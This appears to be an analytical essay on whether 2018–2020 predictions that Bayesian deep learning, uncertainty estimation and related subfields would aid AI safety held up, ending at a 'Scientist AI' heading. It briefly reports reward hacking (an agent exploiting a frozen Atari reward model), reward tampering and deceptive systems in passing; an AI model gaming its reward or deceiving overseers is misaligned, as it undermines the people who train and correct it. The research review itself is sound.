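# How well predictions from 2018 to 2020 about which machine learning subfields would aid AI safety have held up

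## What was predicted, by whom, and how to judge it

AI safety researchers try to keep artificial intelligence from causing harm its designers did not intend. A large part of the field is alignment, which means getting an AI system to do what its designers or users want. Much of the work concerns systems more capable than any that exist, which makes the field hard to plan because researchers have to choose techniques before anyone knows how those systems will be designed.

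Between 2018 and 2020, many researchers thought that a few subfields of machine learning would matter a great deal for AI safety. These included Bayesian deep learning (treating a neural network's internal settings as uncertain quantities instead of fixed numbers), uncertainty estimation more generally (attaching a trustworthy degree of confidence to a model's output), active learning (letting the learner choose which examples humans label, so that it needs fewer labels) and causal inference (telling causes from mere correlations). Some also favored model-based reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to predict the results of its actions and plans before it acts. Some people even chose doctorates in Bayesian methods because they expected the field to help with safety. AI systems have since changed enough, and researchers have run enough experiments, to assess how these expectations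 held up.

### The systems people pictured

In 2018 the most striking AI systems played games. DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten one of the world's best Go players in 2016, and several laboratories were working on Atari games and the multiplayer video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II. These systems relied on reinforcement learning, in which an agent interacts with an environment in steps. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as a frame of the game, and a numerical reward, then picks an action. The agent's policy is the rule for choosing the next action based on what has happened so far, and training adjusts the policy to collect more reward. In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters.

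Most such agents started from scratch. An Atari agent began by pressing buttons at random and could need weeks of playing time to learn one game. Many people expected the same method, with bigger networks and more complex environments, to lead to robots and software assistants, and eventually to general intelligence. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrated its problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot that learns by trial and error. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, thought practically any valuable computer work could be framed as a reinforcement learning problem. Large language models, which now dominate the field, were only beginning. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, GPT-3 in 2020 and ChatGPT in late 2022.

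An agent that starts from nothing has no information about vases, or about people who mind when a vase breaks. It can learn about them only from rewards and accidents. With this kind of agent in mind, people worried that human feedback would be scarce, that exploration would be dangerous, and that the agent might do anything in an unfamiliar room. A language model starts with this kind of information because it has already trained on an enormous amount of human writing. Leike and colleagues suggested, in a single paragraph, that alignment might prove easier for agents that had already learned broad concepts such as theory of mind (a grasp of what other people think and want), because people would then need much less effort to convey their intentions.

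### Reward models and human feedback

A game supplies its own score. Answering email or running a business does not, and a designer who tries to write one down will usually leave something out. A reward model fills the gap: it is a model that learns from human judgements to score an AI system's behaviour during training. In the commonest version, people look at two samples of behaviour and pick the better one, and the reward model learns to give the preferred sample the higher score. The usual formula sets the probability that a person prefers sample A to sample B at

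1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

where r is the score. Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of about 2.2 points means odds of nine to one. A reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the agent to score well under the reward model. The whole procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, break into collecting the feedback, modelling the reward and optimising the policy.

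The procedure has stayed much the same since 2018, but its setting has changed. The successes that Jan Leike and colleagues could cite then were in gridworlds (toy mazes on a grid), Atari games and simulated motor control. Five years later Leike, by then head of alignment at OpenAI, told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that developers were using RLHF to align large language models. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, a theoretical text from October 2026, defines RLHF as a way to fine-tune large language models.

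By 2018, researchers had seen reward models fail badly. Leike and colleagues reprint results from an experiment in which Ibarz and colleagues froze a fully trained reward model for an Atari game and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The agent's score under the reward model kept rising while its true game score collapsed. This is an example of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in ways the designers did not intend. Distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on, probably contributes to many such failures. Once an agent behaves in ways unlike anything people have rated, the reward model's scores are little better than guesses.

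### Two kinds of uncertainty

Most of the hopes for uncertainty research rest on the idea that a guess does less damage if the system flags it as a guess. They also depend on separating two kinds of uncertainty that a single confidence figure combines. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the data itself, so more data does not reduce it. Nobody can predict a fair coin better than half the time, for example. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, which more data would reduce. A coin that may be loaded becomes easier to predict after a hundred tosses.

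An ensemble is a practical way to tell the two kinds of uncertainty apart. Developers train several models for the same task and measure how much their predictions differ. If four networks each put the chance that a scan shows a tumour at 50%, their predictions consistently indicate that the scan is ambiguous. But if two put it at 95% and two at 5%, the average is still 50%, yet the networks have learned different rules from the same data, so the data were not enough to settle this case. A doctor should look at the scan, and the diagnosis would make it a useful new training example.

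Bayesian methods are a more formal way to get the same information. They estimate the posterior, which is the probability distribution over a model's parameters given the data, and measure uncertainty by how much predictions vary across it. Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for a large network, so the results depend on the approximation. Calibration is a separate property, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. A well-calibrated model is right on 80% of the answers to which it assigns 80% confidence.

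*Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a 2016 talk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, gives the clearest account of how people hoped to use disagreement between models. It describes "knows what it knows" learning, in which the learner keeps a set of models that have done well so far and compares their predictions on each new example. If the predictions are within a small tolerance ε of one another, the learner answers. Otherwise it declines, a person supplies the label, and the learner uses that label to rule out some of the models. The learner fails if any answer is off by more than ε or if it declines too often.

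A learner can win this game with high probability when the candidate models form a small finite set or a simple linear family with few dimensions. The speaker acknowledged that the true model has to be among the candidates, which is unrealistic for anything as large as the world, and that the method works only for very simple families. Deep networks are far outside those families. The hope that followed was, in effect, that ensembles and approximate posteriors would give deep networks roughly the same ability without the proof.

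### Five challenges and ten approaches

Leike and colleagues, nearly all of them at DeepMind, combined these pieces into one of the fullest research plans of the period. They proposed to split alignment into two parts, with a reward model learning from the user what to achieve and reinforcement learning working out how to achieve it. The plan assumes that a model can learn a user's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks judging a result is easier than producing it. For tasks too hard for a person to judge unaided, they suggested that agents from earlier rounds of training should help. To train an agent that writes novels, for example, one would first train helpers that summarise plots and check grammar.

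"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" describes five expected challenges. First, a good reward model might need so much feedback that collecting it is too expensive. Second, the feedback might cover too narrow a range of situations, leaving the reward model unreliable in those the agent has never visited. The third is reward hacking, which includes gaming, where the agent exploits an error in the reward model, and tampering, where it interferes with the process that computes the reward. The fourth is unacceptable outcomes, mistakes too serious to make even once, such as a cooking robot using a poisonous ingredient. The agent has to learn about these without trying them. The fifth is the reward-result gap, where the reward model is correct but the agent still fails to behave accordingly, perhaps because it explored too little in training.

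*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* lists ten approaches to these challenges. The table below follows the paper's chart, with a short explanation of each approach.

| Approach | What it involves | Target challenges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Online feedback | People keep rating the agent while it trains, so that the reward model keeps pace | Amount of feedback, feedback distribution, reward hacking |
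| Off-policy feedback | People rate situations the agent has not yet reached | Reward hacking, unacceptable outcomes |
| Leveraging existing data | Models learn about human intentions from existing video and prose | Amount of feedback |
| Hierarchical feedback | People rate small steps as well as overall results | Amount of feedback |
| Natural language | People give instructions and feedback in words | Amount of feedback, feedback distribution |
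| Model-based RL | The agent uses a world model, which predicts what will happen after each possible action, to plan before it acts | Reward hacking, unacceptable outcomes |
| Side-constraints | A learned filter blocks some actions outright | Reward hacking, unacceptable outcomes |
| Adversarial training | Developers hunt for inputs that break the system and train on them | Reward hacking, unacceptable outcomes, reward-result gap |
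| Uncertainty estimates | The reward model reports how unsure it is, and the agent asks for help or plays safe | Amount of feedback, feedback distribution, reward-result gap |
| Inductive bias | Designers build in assumptions that steer how a model generalises | Amount of feedback, feedback distribution, reward-result gap |

Uncertainty estimates and model-based reinforcement learning each have a row. Bayesian methods and active learning are covered under uncertainty estimates. Neither causal inference nor interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained network, is among the ten. Leike and colleagues discussed interpretability separately, as one of several ways to gain trust in an agent, along with testing and formal verification.

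They proposed two uses for uncertainty estimates. The system could use them to choose the most informative situations for people to label (active learning). It could also defer to a person, or act cautiously, when an input looks unlike its training data. The row doesn't list reward hacking as a target, although later researchers tried using uncertainty estimates against it.

The paper's next paragraph raises serious doubts about this plan for Bayesian deep learning. According to the paper, plain ensembles were already a very strong rival to the Bayesian approximations. Bayesian methods were not enough in practice to calibrate deep networks, and handling unfamiliar inputs reliably would require better uncertainty estimates than deep learning could then provide.

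The row on existing data now looks like the oddest. Leike and colleagues estimated that paying people to annotate every feature-length film in the Internet Movie Database, about 500,000 hours, would cost roughly $50 million. They named unsupervised pretraining, in which a model learns from raw data without labels, as the alternative to annotation. Developers now build language models this way. The 2018 paper gave it half of a short paragraph, and the chart shows the whole row helping with only one of five challenges.

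None of this was strictly a forecast. Leike and colleagues called the approaches "directions to explore" and wrote that more research was needed to show whether they were fruitful. They also warned against treating the whole agenda as a plan that would achieve alignment if carried out.

### Other lists from the period

The 2018 plan followed several earlier agendas. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues set out five problems: negative side effects, reward hacking, scalable oversight (supervising a system when full human evaluation is impractical), safe exploration and robustness to distributional shift. MIRI listed eight research directions the same year. Future of Life Institute's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017) combined both lists with older agendas in a map of well over a hundred topics. The map lists active learning, Bayesian feature selection and causal identification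 under the management of uncertainty.

Funders drew up lists too. Open Philanthropy's *AI Fellowship* paid for doctorates in machine learning by students who wanted to reduce catastrophic risks from AI; Open Philanthropy is a large American grant-maker that now goes by the name Coefficient Giving. It sorted promising topics into three categories:

- Reward learning asks how to train a system on goals too complex to write down. Learning from human feedback belongs here, as does making economical use of scarce human supervision.
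- Reliability asks how to make a system behave well on inputs that differ from its training data or that an adversary has designed to mislead it. Calibration, distribution shift and "knows what it knows" learning all fall under this heading.
- Interpretability asks how to inspect and understand what a model has learned.

Open Philanthropy spent a modest sum on the three fellowship classes from 2018 to 2020, less than $6 million in total. Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2018) reports that the first class had seven students, chosen from more than 180 applicants, who shared about $1.1 million over five years. Open Philanthropy added eight students in 2019. In 2020, applications more than doubled, to over 380, and it picked ten.

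The list of topics is a rough guide to what the funder believed in 2018, because its published wording mentions Anthropic, a company that did not exist before 2021. The method behind the list is more informative. Open Philanthropy's staff imagined very powerful systems built with the most common methods of the day, asked how those systems might go wrong, and looked for research that would help. This is a sensible procedure, and its results depend on which methods are common when the list is written. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), a call for proposals in technical AI safety, has 21 research areas, compared with the fellowship's three broad categories.

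Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, gave uncertainty an even more central place in a 2019 research overview. He wrote that a safe system would probably have to represent and act on its uncertainty about both human values and the world. He split the technical problem into generating good reward signals at scale, learning the true reward from imperfect ones, coping with unfamiliar inputs, and acting conservatively when it is unclear what to do. The last depends directly on uncertainty estimates, and he thought the available methods were inadequate for the purpose. He considered detecting failures in advance, for example through interpretability or deliberate attempts to break a system, as important as solving the technical problem. He also observed that reward hacking seemed to be growing in systems already in use.

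Rohin Shah's review of AI safety work from 2018 and 2019 barely covered uncertainty estimation, interpretability or adversarial examples, although it linked to more than 300 articles on subjects such as learning human values, agents that accept correction, and schemes for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Shah considered the omitted fields relevant but explained that he had not been following them closely. The omission suggests that people who thought full time about advanced AI and people who built uncertainty estimates were, to a fair extent, reading different papers. Bayesian deep learning researchers could sincerely write that their work would help with AI safety, even though someone reviewing a year of the safety literature might hardly come across it.

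### Problem claims and method claims

These documents contain two kinds of prediction. A problem claim predicts that a certain problem will matter for safety, such as models not knowing when they are wrong. A method claim predicts that a certain technique will help solve such a problem. The 2018 chart contains five problem claims, one for each challenge, and 22 method claims, one for each pairing of an approach with a challenge. Someone can be right that reward models will fail on unfamiliar inputs but wrong that Bayesian networks will solve this. A career choice usually depends on the method claim, because people train in techniques, but the arguments that persuade them are mostly about the problem.

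Three tests apply to a claim about a method. The method must beat simpler alternatives on large models at a cost someone would pay, developers must use it, and it must have reduced a safety failure, not only raised capability. These tests are close to the standard Leike and colleagues set for themselves. They wanted alignment techniques that would scale with the systems, avoid making aligned agents more expensive or less capable than others, and leave new systems more aligned in practice than current ones.

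Each test has a weakness. Experiments on large models are expensive, so some good ideas may never have had a fair trial. Companies do not publish everything they do, and they drop methods because they are expensive or inconvenient. If no developer uses a technique, that is decent evidence that it has not helped so far, but only weak evidence that it could not help.

The question about safety failures is the hardest to answer, because capability and safety overlap. Leike and colleagues noted that a more capable agent might be more likely to surprise its designers but also better at avoiding unsafe states. A world model that helps a robot learn to walk in half the time improves capability, but it counts as reducing safety failures only if someone has measured fewer falls or fewer of the other failures the designers feared.

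RLHF is a convenient test case because it works on large models and developers use it. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* credits it with large gains in the helpfulness, truthfulness and controllability of language models. More helpfulness mostly makes a better product, but more truthfulness and control reduce failures that safety researchers care about, so RLHF passes. However, Leike told 80,000 Hours in 2023 that he did not expect it to scale, because it relies on people judging which of two answers is better, which they can no longer do once the tasks are hard enough.

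Claims of both sorts then receive one of four verdicts.

| Verdict | For a problem claim | For a method claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Borne out | The problem shows up in large models much as people described it, and developers work against it | The method passes all three tests |
| Borne out in another form | The problem shows up, but in a different setting or by a different route | A different technique that relies on the same mechanism passes the tests |
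| Faded | The problem did not show up, or it stopped mattering | Researchers tried the method and it fell short, or they dropped it for something simpler |
| Untested | The systems in which it could show up do not exist yet, or nobody has looked | Nobody has run the trial that would decide the matter |

"Borne out in another form" could describe almost any prediction if applied loosely, so it should apply only when the method now in use shares a mechanism with the predicted one, as well as a goal. Suppose someone predicted that Bayesian networks would flag their own errors. If developers now rely on a human reviewer to catch those errors, the prediction about the method gets no credit. It gets some if they compare several models' answers, because the Bayesian method also relied on disagreement between plausible models.

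Most of the claims were hedged, and few carried numbers or dates. Amodei and colleagues called some of their suggestions preliminary ideas. MIRI's speaker was not confident in the assumptions behind the institute's own agenda, including that future systems would resemble the machine learning of the day. Open Philanthropy cautioned that not all work on its topics would bear on alignment. Steinhardt expected some of his judgements to be wrong and could imagine changing his mind after an hour's conversation with the right person. Andrew Critch, who gave research areas numerical scores in 2020, was a rare exception. The caution was honest, but it means that hardly any of these claims can be proved wrong as clearly as a dated forecast can. A map of more than a hundred topics was also bound to include some that turned out to be useful, so listing one of them is weak evidence of foresight unless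 the writer also ranked it above the rest or explained how it would help.

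## Bayesian deep learning

Ordinary training looks for one setting of a network's weights (the parameters that set the strength of its connections) that fits the data well, and the finished model uses that setting for everything. Many other settings usually fit the data about as well, and they can give quite different answers on unfamiliar inputs. Bayesian deep learning takes all of them into account. It starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the weights that the designer picks before seeing any data, and updates it with Bayes' rule to get the posterior:

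p(w | D) ∝ p(D | w) p(w)

Here w stands for the weights and D for the training data. A setting's posterior probability is proportional to its prior probability times the probability it gives to the data. To predict an answer y for a new input x, the model averages the predictions of all possible settings, weighted by the posterior:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Suppose a coin lands heads three times in three tosses. The best-fitting hypothesis is that it always lands heads, so a model that uses only this hypothesis predicts heads with 100% confidence. If every bias was equally likely beforehand, averaging over the posterior gives heads a probability of 80%, rising to 99.7% after 300 heads in 300 tosses. Averaging makes predictions confident only once there is enough data, which is how people hoped neural networks would behave.

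### What the posterior costs

One way to avoid computing the exact integral is to approximate the posterior with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution around one good setting of the weights. This requires a variance for each weight and a covariance for each pair, which measures how far a change in one weight can make up for a change in the other. For a network with a billion weights, which is small for a language model, the full covariance matrix has 10^18 entries. At four bytes each, they take up four exabytes, a billion times the four gigabytes that the network itself needs. The matrix is symmetric, so about half the entries are redundant, but two exabytes is still impractical.

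Researchers therefore use cruder approximations. In variational inference, they choose a simple family of distributions and train its settings to match the posterior as closely as possible. The usual family treats every weight as independent, so a billion weights need only two billion numbers, a mean and a variance for each. Training maximises

E_q[log p(D | w)] − KL(q ‖ p)

where q is the approximation and p the prior. The first term is higher when weights drawn from q fit the data, and the second is a penalty for moving away from the prior. The independence assumption makes the method affordable, but it often leads to understated uncertainty.

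After ordinary training, the Laplace approximation measures how sharply the training loss (the error that training minimises) rises as the weights move away from their final values. If the loss hardly changes when a weight moves, the data barely constrain that weight, so it gets a large variance. The covariance matrix is the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. This matrix has an entry for every pair of weights, which makes it enormous for a large network, so researchers keep only parts of it or treat only the last layer as uncertain. A last layer with 1,000 inputs and ten outputs has 10,000 weights and a covariance matrix of 10^8 entries, or 400 megabytes.

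Dropout requires even less computation. Many developers already used it during training, switching off random parts of a network to stop it from memorising the data. Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani argued in 2016 that this amounts to approximate Bayesian inference. A user can leave dropout on after training, run the same input through the network 30 times and treat the spread of the answers as a measure of uncertainty.

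### The argument for safety

*Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (McAllister, Gal and colleagues, 2017) sets out the safety argument for self-driving cars in detail. These cars typically pass information from perception software, which works out what is around the car, to prediction software, which estimates what other road users will do, and then to decision software, which steers and brakes. In the first fatal crash of an assisted-driving system, the perception software mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky, and the error carried through to the decision software.

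McAllister and colleagues' main example is a hypothetical intersection where an oncoming car is about to turn across the autonomous car's path, but the perception software misses the oncoming car's indicator light. A conventional network passes on a hard label such as "going straight", with no measure of uncertainty for the later stages to use. A Bayesian network might make the same mistake but also pass on, say, a 30% chance that the other car will turn, which is high enough to justify slowing down. McAllister and colleagues wanted every component to pass on its uncertainty in this way. They considered ensembles less suitable because their uncertainties cannot necessarily be combined meaningfully from one component to the next.

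The argument is sound if the network does report something like 30%, but it was unclear whether it would. McAllister and colleagues acknowledged that existing approximations could understate uncertainty and that the prior might favour the wrong models. Others also found the idea attractive. For example, *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (2019) describes Bayesian networks as particularly appealing for safety-critical uses.

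Gal moved from Cambridge to Oxford and built a research group there around these methods. By 2017 he listed AI safety among the opportunities that the link between dropout and Bayesian inference had created. The methods seemed easy to extend from cars to advanced AI, since an agent that recognised unfamiliar situations could stop and ask for help. David Krueger, a co-author of the 2018 reward modelling plan, devoted part of a doctoral thesis, *AI Alignment and Generalization in Deep Learning* (2021), to how Bayesian deep learning could help with alignment. The thesis also includes a Bayesian method that Krueger and co-workers had tested on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, for active learning and for detecting anomalous or adversarial inputs.

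### Does the posterior predict well?

Most researchers assumed that the true posterior would give excellent predictions and that approximating it was the hard part. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues tested this assumption in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020), using two fairly small networks. One sorted photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, into ten categories, and the other judged whether film reviews were positive. The team used a sampling method that moves through the space of possible weights, visiting each region roughly in proportion to its posterior probability, and then averaged the predictions of the sampled networks.

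They also varied a number called the temperature, T, which sharpens or flattens the posterior:

p_T(w | D) ∝ (p(D | w) p(w))^(1/T)

At T = 1, this is the ordinary posterior. At T = 0.1, it is what Bayes' rule would give if every training example had appeared ten times and the prior were correspondingly sharper. Bayesian theory doesn't justify counting the evidence ten times, so T = 1 should have worked best.

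Wenzel and colleagues found that averaging predictions over the Bayes posterior did worse than a single network trained in the ordinary way. Predictions improved when they lowered the posterior's temperature, T, below the value of 1 that Bayesian theory prescribes, and they named this the cold posterior effect. On photographs, accuracy improved markedly once T fell below 0.1, and the averaged predictions still beat the single network at T = 0.0001. On film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. Colder posteriors were also better calibrated on the photographs, so anyone who wanted uncertainty estimates for safety also had to depart from the theory.

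A faulty sampler could have explained the result, so they tested theirs on a small artificial problem in which T = 1 had to be best. There it agreed with a slower, gold-standard method. The prior looked more suspicious, because a typical random network drawn from the standard prior assigned nearly all the training images to the same few categories, which is an absurd starting belief. But changing the prior's variance did not remove the effect. In a further experiment, larger networks needed colder temperatures, which was discouraging for anyone hoping to scale the method up.

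Wenzel and colleagues also searched the earlier literature and found several successful papers that had used cold posteriors, at least two of them by accident. They knew of no published work in which Bayesian deep learning performed well at T = 1 and, as of early 2020, no publicised industrial use of Bayesian neural networks.

A year later, *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) disputed much of this. Izmailov and colleagues ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the gold-standard method, on networks of practical design, using 512 of Google's specialised chips. Each new sample on CIFAR-10 took 70,248 steps, and each step required a pass over the whole training set. Their three chains of 290 samples took about 61 million passes in total, whereas Wenzel and colleagues had trained their ordinary baseline with 200. Izmailov and colleagues wanted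 to find out what faster methods were approximating, and were not proposing that anyone work this way.

On test data similar to the training data, the near-exact posterior at T = 1 beat every other method tested, including an ensemble of 50 separately trained networks, on both accuracy and the probability it gave to the right answers. Izmailov and colleagues attributed the cold posterior effect largely to data augmentation, which adds flipped or shifted copies of training images. When they turned augmentation off in Wenzel and colleagues' code, the effect disappeared.

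Their tests on unfamiliar data matter more for safety. They first tested whether a network trained on CIFAR-10 could detect images from a different collection. The scores below give the chance that the method rates a random unfamiliar image as more suspicious than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | CIFAR-100 (other small photographs) | SVHN (house numbers) |
| --- | --- | --- |
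| Near-exact Bayesian posterior | 0.857 | 0.881 |
| Ensemble | 0.853 | 0.853 |
| ODIN, a specialised detector | 0.858 | 0.967 |
| Mahalanobis, a specialised detector | 0.882 | 0.991 |

The posterior beat the ensemble, but only narrowly on the harder comparison. Detectors built for the task did much better on images of house numbers without using a posterior.

The results on distribution shift were worse. Izmailov and colleagues corrupted CIFAR-10 test images in 16 ways, such as adding noise, at five levels of severity. The near-exact posterior was the least robust of the methods they compared. Under severe corruption, even a single ordinary network was more accurate.

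A likely reason is that the training data do not determine every weight. If some pattern of pixels never varies in training, the weights that respond to it do not affect the fit, so the posterior leaves them as spread out as they were in the prior. Noise in a test image can then activate the pattern, and those arbitrary weights disturb the prediction. Ordinary training usually includes a penalty on large weights, which shrinks the unused ones towards zero. This explanation fits another of their findings, that cooling the posterior made it considerably more robust to noise.

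The argument about cold posteriors continued. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reports that each of the three factors in its title can produce the effect alone. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) attributes the effect to underfitting, meaning that the model does not fit the training data closely enough. These explanations largely reconcile the effect with Bayesian theory, which predicts good results only when the prior and the model are reasonable. They are less useful to developers of safe systems, who would have to find a good temperature by trial and error. Developers can tune the temperature on held-out data that resemble the training data, but safety researchers worry about cases for which they have no held-out data.

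### The defence

Andrew Gordon Wilson, a professor at New York University and a co-author of the 2021 experiments, had defended the field in *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020). He argued that the essence of the Bayesian approach is averaging over many settings of the weights instead of relying on one, and that priors and Bayes' rule matter less. He also argued that neural networks benefit more than most models from averaging, because many different settings of their weights fit the data.

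On this view, ensembles are a form of Bayesian approximation rather than a rival to Bayesian methods. Training a network several times from different random starting points finds good solutions in different regions of the posterior, so averaging their predictions roughly approximates the integral. A typical variational or Laplace approximation explores only the area around one solution, where the networks tend to make similar predictions. Wilson concluded that the success of ensembles is a reason to pursue the Bayesian approach.

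The experiments by Izmailov and colleagues support part of this argument. Ensembles matched the near-exact posterior's predictions more closely than standard variational inference did, and about as closely as a common sampling method did. But ensembles were consistently more robust than the near-exact posterior on corrupted images. Closeness to the posterior can't explain that advantage, so if ensembles are approximately Bayesian, part of their value under distribution shift seems to come from how they differ from the posterior.

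The dispute matters for judging the predictions because researchers who bet on Bayesian deep learning for safety mostly bet on better approximations to the posterior. McAllister and colleagues had preferred these to ensembles. An ensemble needs no prior, covariance matrix or special training algorithm, and the 2018 reward modelling plan had already warned that plain ensembles were hard to beat. Wilson's argument explains well why ensembles work, but it gives developers little reason to use anything else.

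By 2024, defenders of Bayesian deep learning were mainly arguing that others should take it up. *Position: Bayesian Deep Learning is Needed in the Age of Large-Scale AI* (Papamarkou, Skoularidou and colleagues, 2024) presents the views of 25 researchers, including Wilson and a co-author of the cold posterior paper. It opens with an example in which Microsoft's Bing Chat was asked whether a formula for sulfuric acid, written in a text notation, was osmium tetroxide. Bing Chat said yes and gave its confidence as 100%. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, made the same mistake with 90% confidence. The confidence that models of that period reported was clearly a poor guide to whether they were right, and Papamarkou and colleagues argued that Bayesian methods were a natural remedy that the field was neglecting.

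Papamarkou and colleagues wrote that adoption had been slow in both research and applications, mainly because of scale. Existing algorithms could handle millions of parameters, while language models had billions. Ensembles didn't solve the problem, because even leading companies struggled to get enough chips to train one large model, let alone five. Papamarkou and colleagues conceded that if uncertainty estimates cost much more than ordinary predictions, a developer might do better to spend the money on a more accurate model. They also called for applications that would take the field beyond proof of concept.

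Their proposed remedies include making only part of a network Bayesian, compressing the posterior and designing dedicated hardware. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024), a thesis on the same problem, also accepts that Bayesian inference does not scale to large networks and datasets the way ordinary training does. It recommends adding Bayesian methods to standard deep learning instead of rebuilding deep learning around them.

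### Two people who made the bet

On 11 January 2022 Marius Hobbhahn, then a doctoral student in Bayesian machine learning in Tübingen, posted a question on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What is the role of Bayesian ML for AI alignment/safety?* Hobbhahn had chosen the field because it seemed relevant to AI safety. Hobbhahn thought the Bayesian framework was powerful and general and might eventually scale to something like general intelligence. Measuring what a model does not know also looked useful for alignment. About a year into the doctorate, Hobbhahn no longer thought the field was likely to be relevant to AI safety.

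Some of the reasons for the change were practical. Transformative AI looked likely to come from very large neural networks, and Bayesian versions of large networks needed a lot of compute and usually arrived years after the originals, which is far too slow for a safety technique. Their uncertainty estimates were also not very good, and simple ensembles often matched or beat them. Hobbhahn's other doubt would remain even if someone solved all the engineering problems, because measuring that a system has the wrong goals does not correct them.

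Confidence estimates are more useful than this objection suggests if a safety scheme depends on them. One person replied to Hobbhahn that several proposals aim to prevent catastrophic errors by letting a system act only when its confidence passes a threshold. A good estimate could then stop a harmful action whatever caused the error. However, the estimate would have to be reliable in the same unusual situations where the near-exact posterior had done badly. A deceptive system is a harder case, because it may be entirely certain about what it is doing.

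Sebastian Farquhar, who had worked on Bayesian deep learning in Gal's group at Oxford, replied that he had begun his own doctorate "with exactly the same reasoning". He shared the doubts about long-term safety but thought the field could still contribute. He warned against assuming that the latest trend would last, since deep reinforcement learning had once been as impressive as large language models were in 2022. He said that many dangerous failures would involve mistaken generalisation, which probability theory could still help researchers understand. He also disputed the description of ensembles as non-Bayesian, citing Wilson.

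Farquhar's other reasons concerned careers more than Bayesian networks. He argued that a doctorate teaches research skills and its topic need not determine what someone works on afterwards, and that statistics would remain useful after the best systems of the time were obsolete. He also thought it healthy for safety researchers to have varied backgrounds instead of all working on the newest subject. These are good reasons to finish a doctorate, but they would apply about as well to many other mathematical subjects, so they do little to support the original prediction.

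Hobbhahn and Farquhar both moved closer to the systems that developers were actually building. After more than two years of Bayesian research, Hobbhahn estimated that fewer than 1% of alignment researchers should work on it, as a hedge in case deep learning stalled. In 2023 he co-founded Apollo Research, which tests advanced models for deception and scheming. Farquhar joined Google DeepMind to work on alignment and, with Gal and others, developed semantic entropy, which measures how much a language model's sampled answers differ in meaning. This method still estimates uncertainty but needs no posterior over weights. These are only two cases, and people who stayed in the field had less reason to write about it on a safety forum. Still, both researchers understood Bayesian methods well, and neither kept the posterior central to his safety work.

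### Smaller posteriors

Bayesian methods for large models now often focus on small parts of them. Developers commonly adapt a language model to a new task by freezing its weights and training a small add-on called a low-rank adapter. A square layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs has about 16.8 million weights. An adapter of rank 8 represents the change to that layer as the product of two thin matrices with 65,536 weights in total. The full covariance matrix for the adapter's weights has about 4.3 billion entries and takes up 17 gigabytes, while the one for the whole layer would take up more than a petabyte. Further shortcuts make it feasible to use a Laplace approximation across many layers.

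Papamarkou and colleagues cite early work of this kind, along with Bayesian reward models, and consider fine-tuning a promising use because fine-tuning datasets are often small. But the posterior covers only what the adapter learned. If the underlying model learned something false from its original training data, every sample from the adapter's posterior starts from that error. The method is therefore better suited to a specialised medical classifier, for instance, than to judging whether a general-purpose model is safe.

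Some researchers still want to estimate the whole posterior. *Position: The Time for Sampling Is Now!* (2026) argues that sampling methods now need no more computation than optimisation-based ones and may soon replace them for Bayesian neural networks. It also acknowledges that adoption remains limited and calls the field's promise of principled uncertainty estimates "long-standing yet unfulfilled". In late 2024, the field's leading researchers met at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany for a seminar, *Rethinking the Role of Bayesianism in the Age of Modern AI*. MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, announced a follow-up workshop of the same name for October 2025.

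### The posterior as a way to study training

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory uses the posterior to understand networks rather than to make predictions. Classical statistics assumes that the loss has a single bowl-shaped minimum, so a Gaussian describes the posterior well once there is enough data. Neural networks violate this assumption. For example, if a network multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, and the correct output is always zero, its loss is proportional to (w₁w₂)². The loss is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the best solutions form a cross, which a Gaussian cannot match.

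The theory measures such shapes with a number λ, the learning coefficient. The volume of weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly like ε^λ as ε gets smaller. An ordinary bowl in d dimensions has λ = d/2, which is 1 for a two-weight bowl, while the cross has λ = 1/2. A lower λ means more nearby settings work almost equally well, so the solution is simpler than its number of weights suggests. With n training examples, the Bayesian penalty for complexity grows like λ log n. The posterior can therefore switch from a simple solution to a more accurate but more complex one as data accumulate.

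Researchers at Timaeus, a non-profit founded in 2023, and elsewhere estimate the learning coefficient λ around a network's current weights during training. In small language models, changes in the estimate have coincided with new internal mechanisms appearing. Researchers hope the same measurements could reveal when a large model acquires a dangerous ability or goal, but nobody has yet shown that they prevent such a failure. Few people predicted this use in 2018, when the argument for Bayesian methods concerned a model's estimates of its own confidence.

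### Scientist AI

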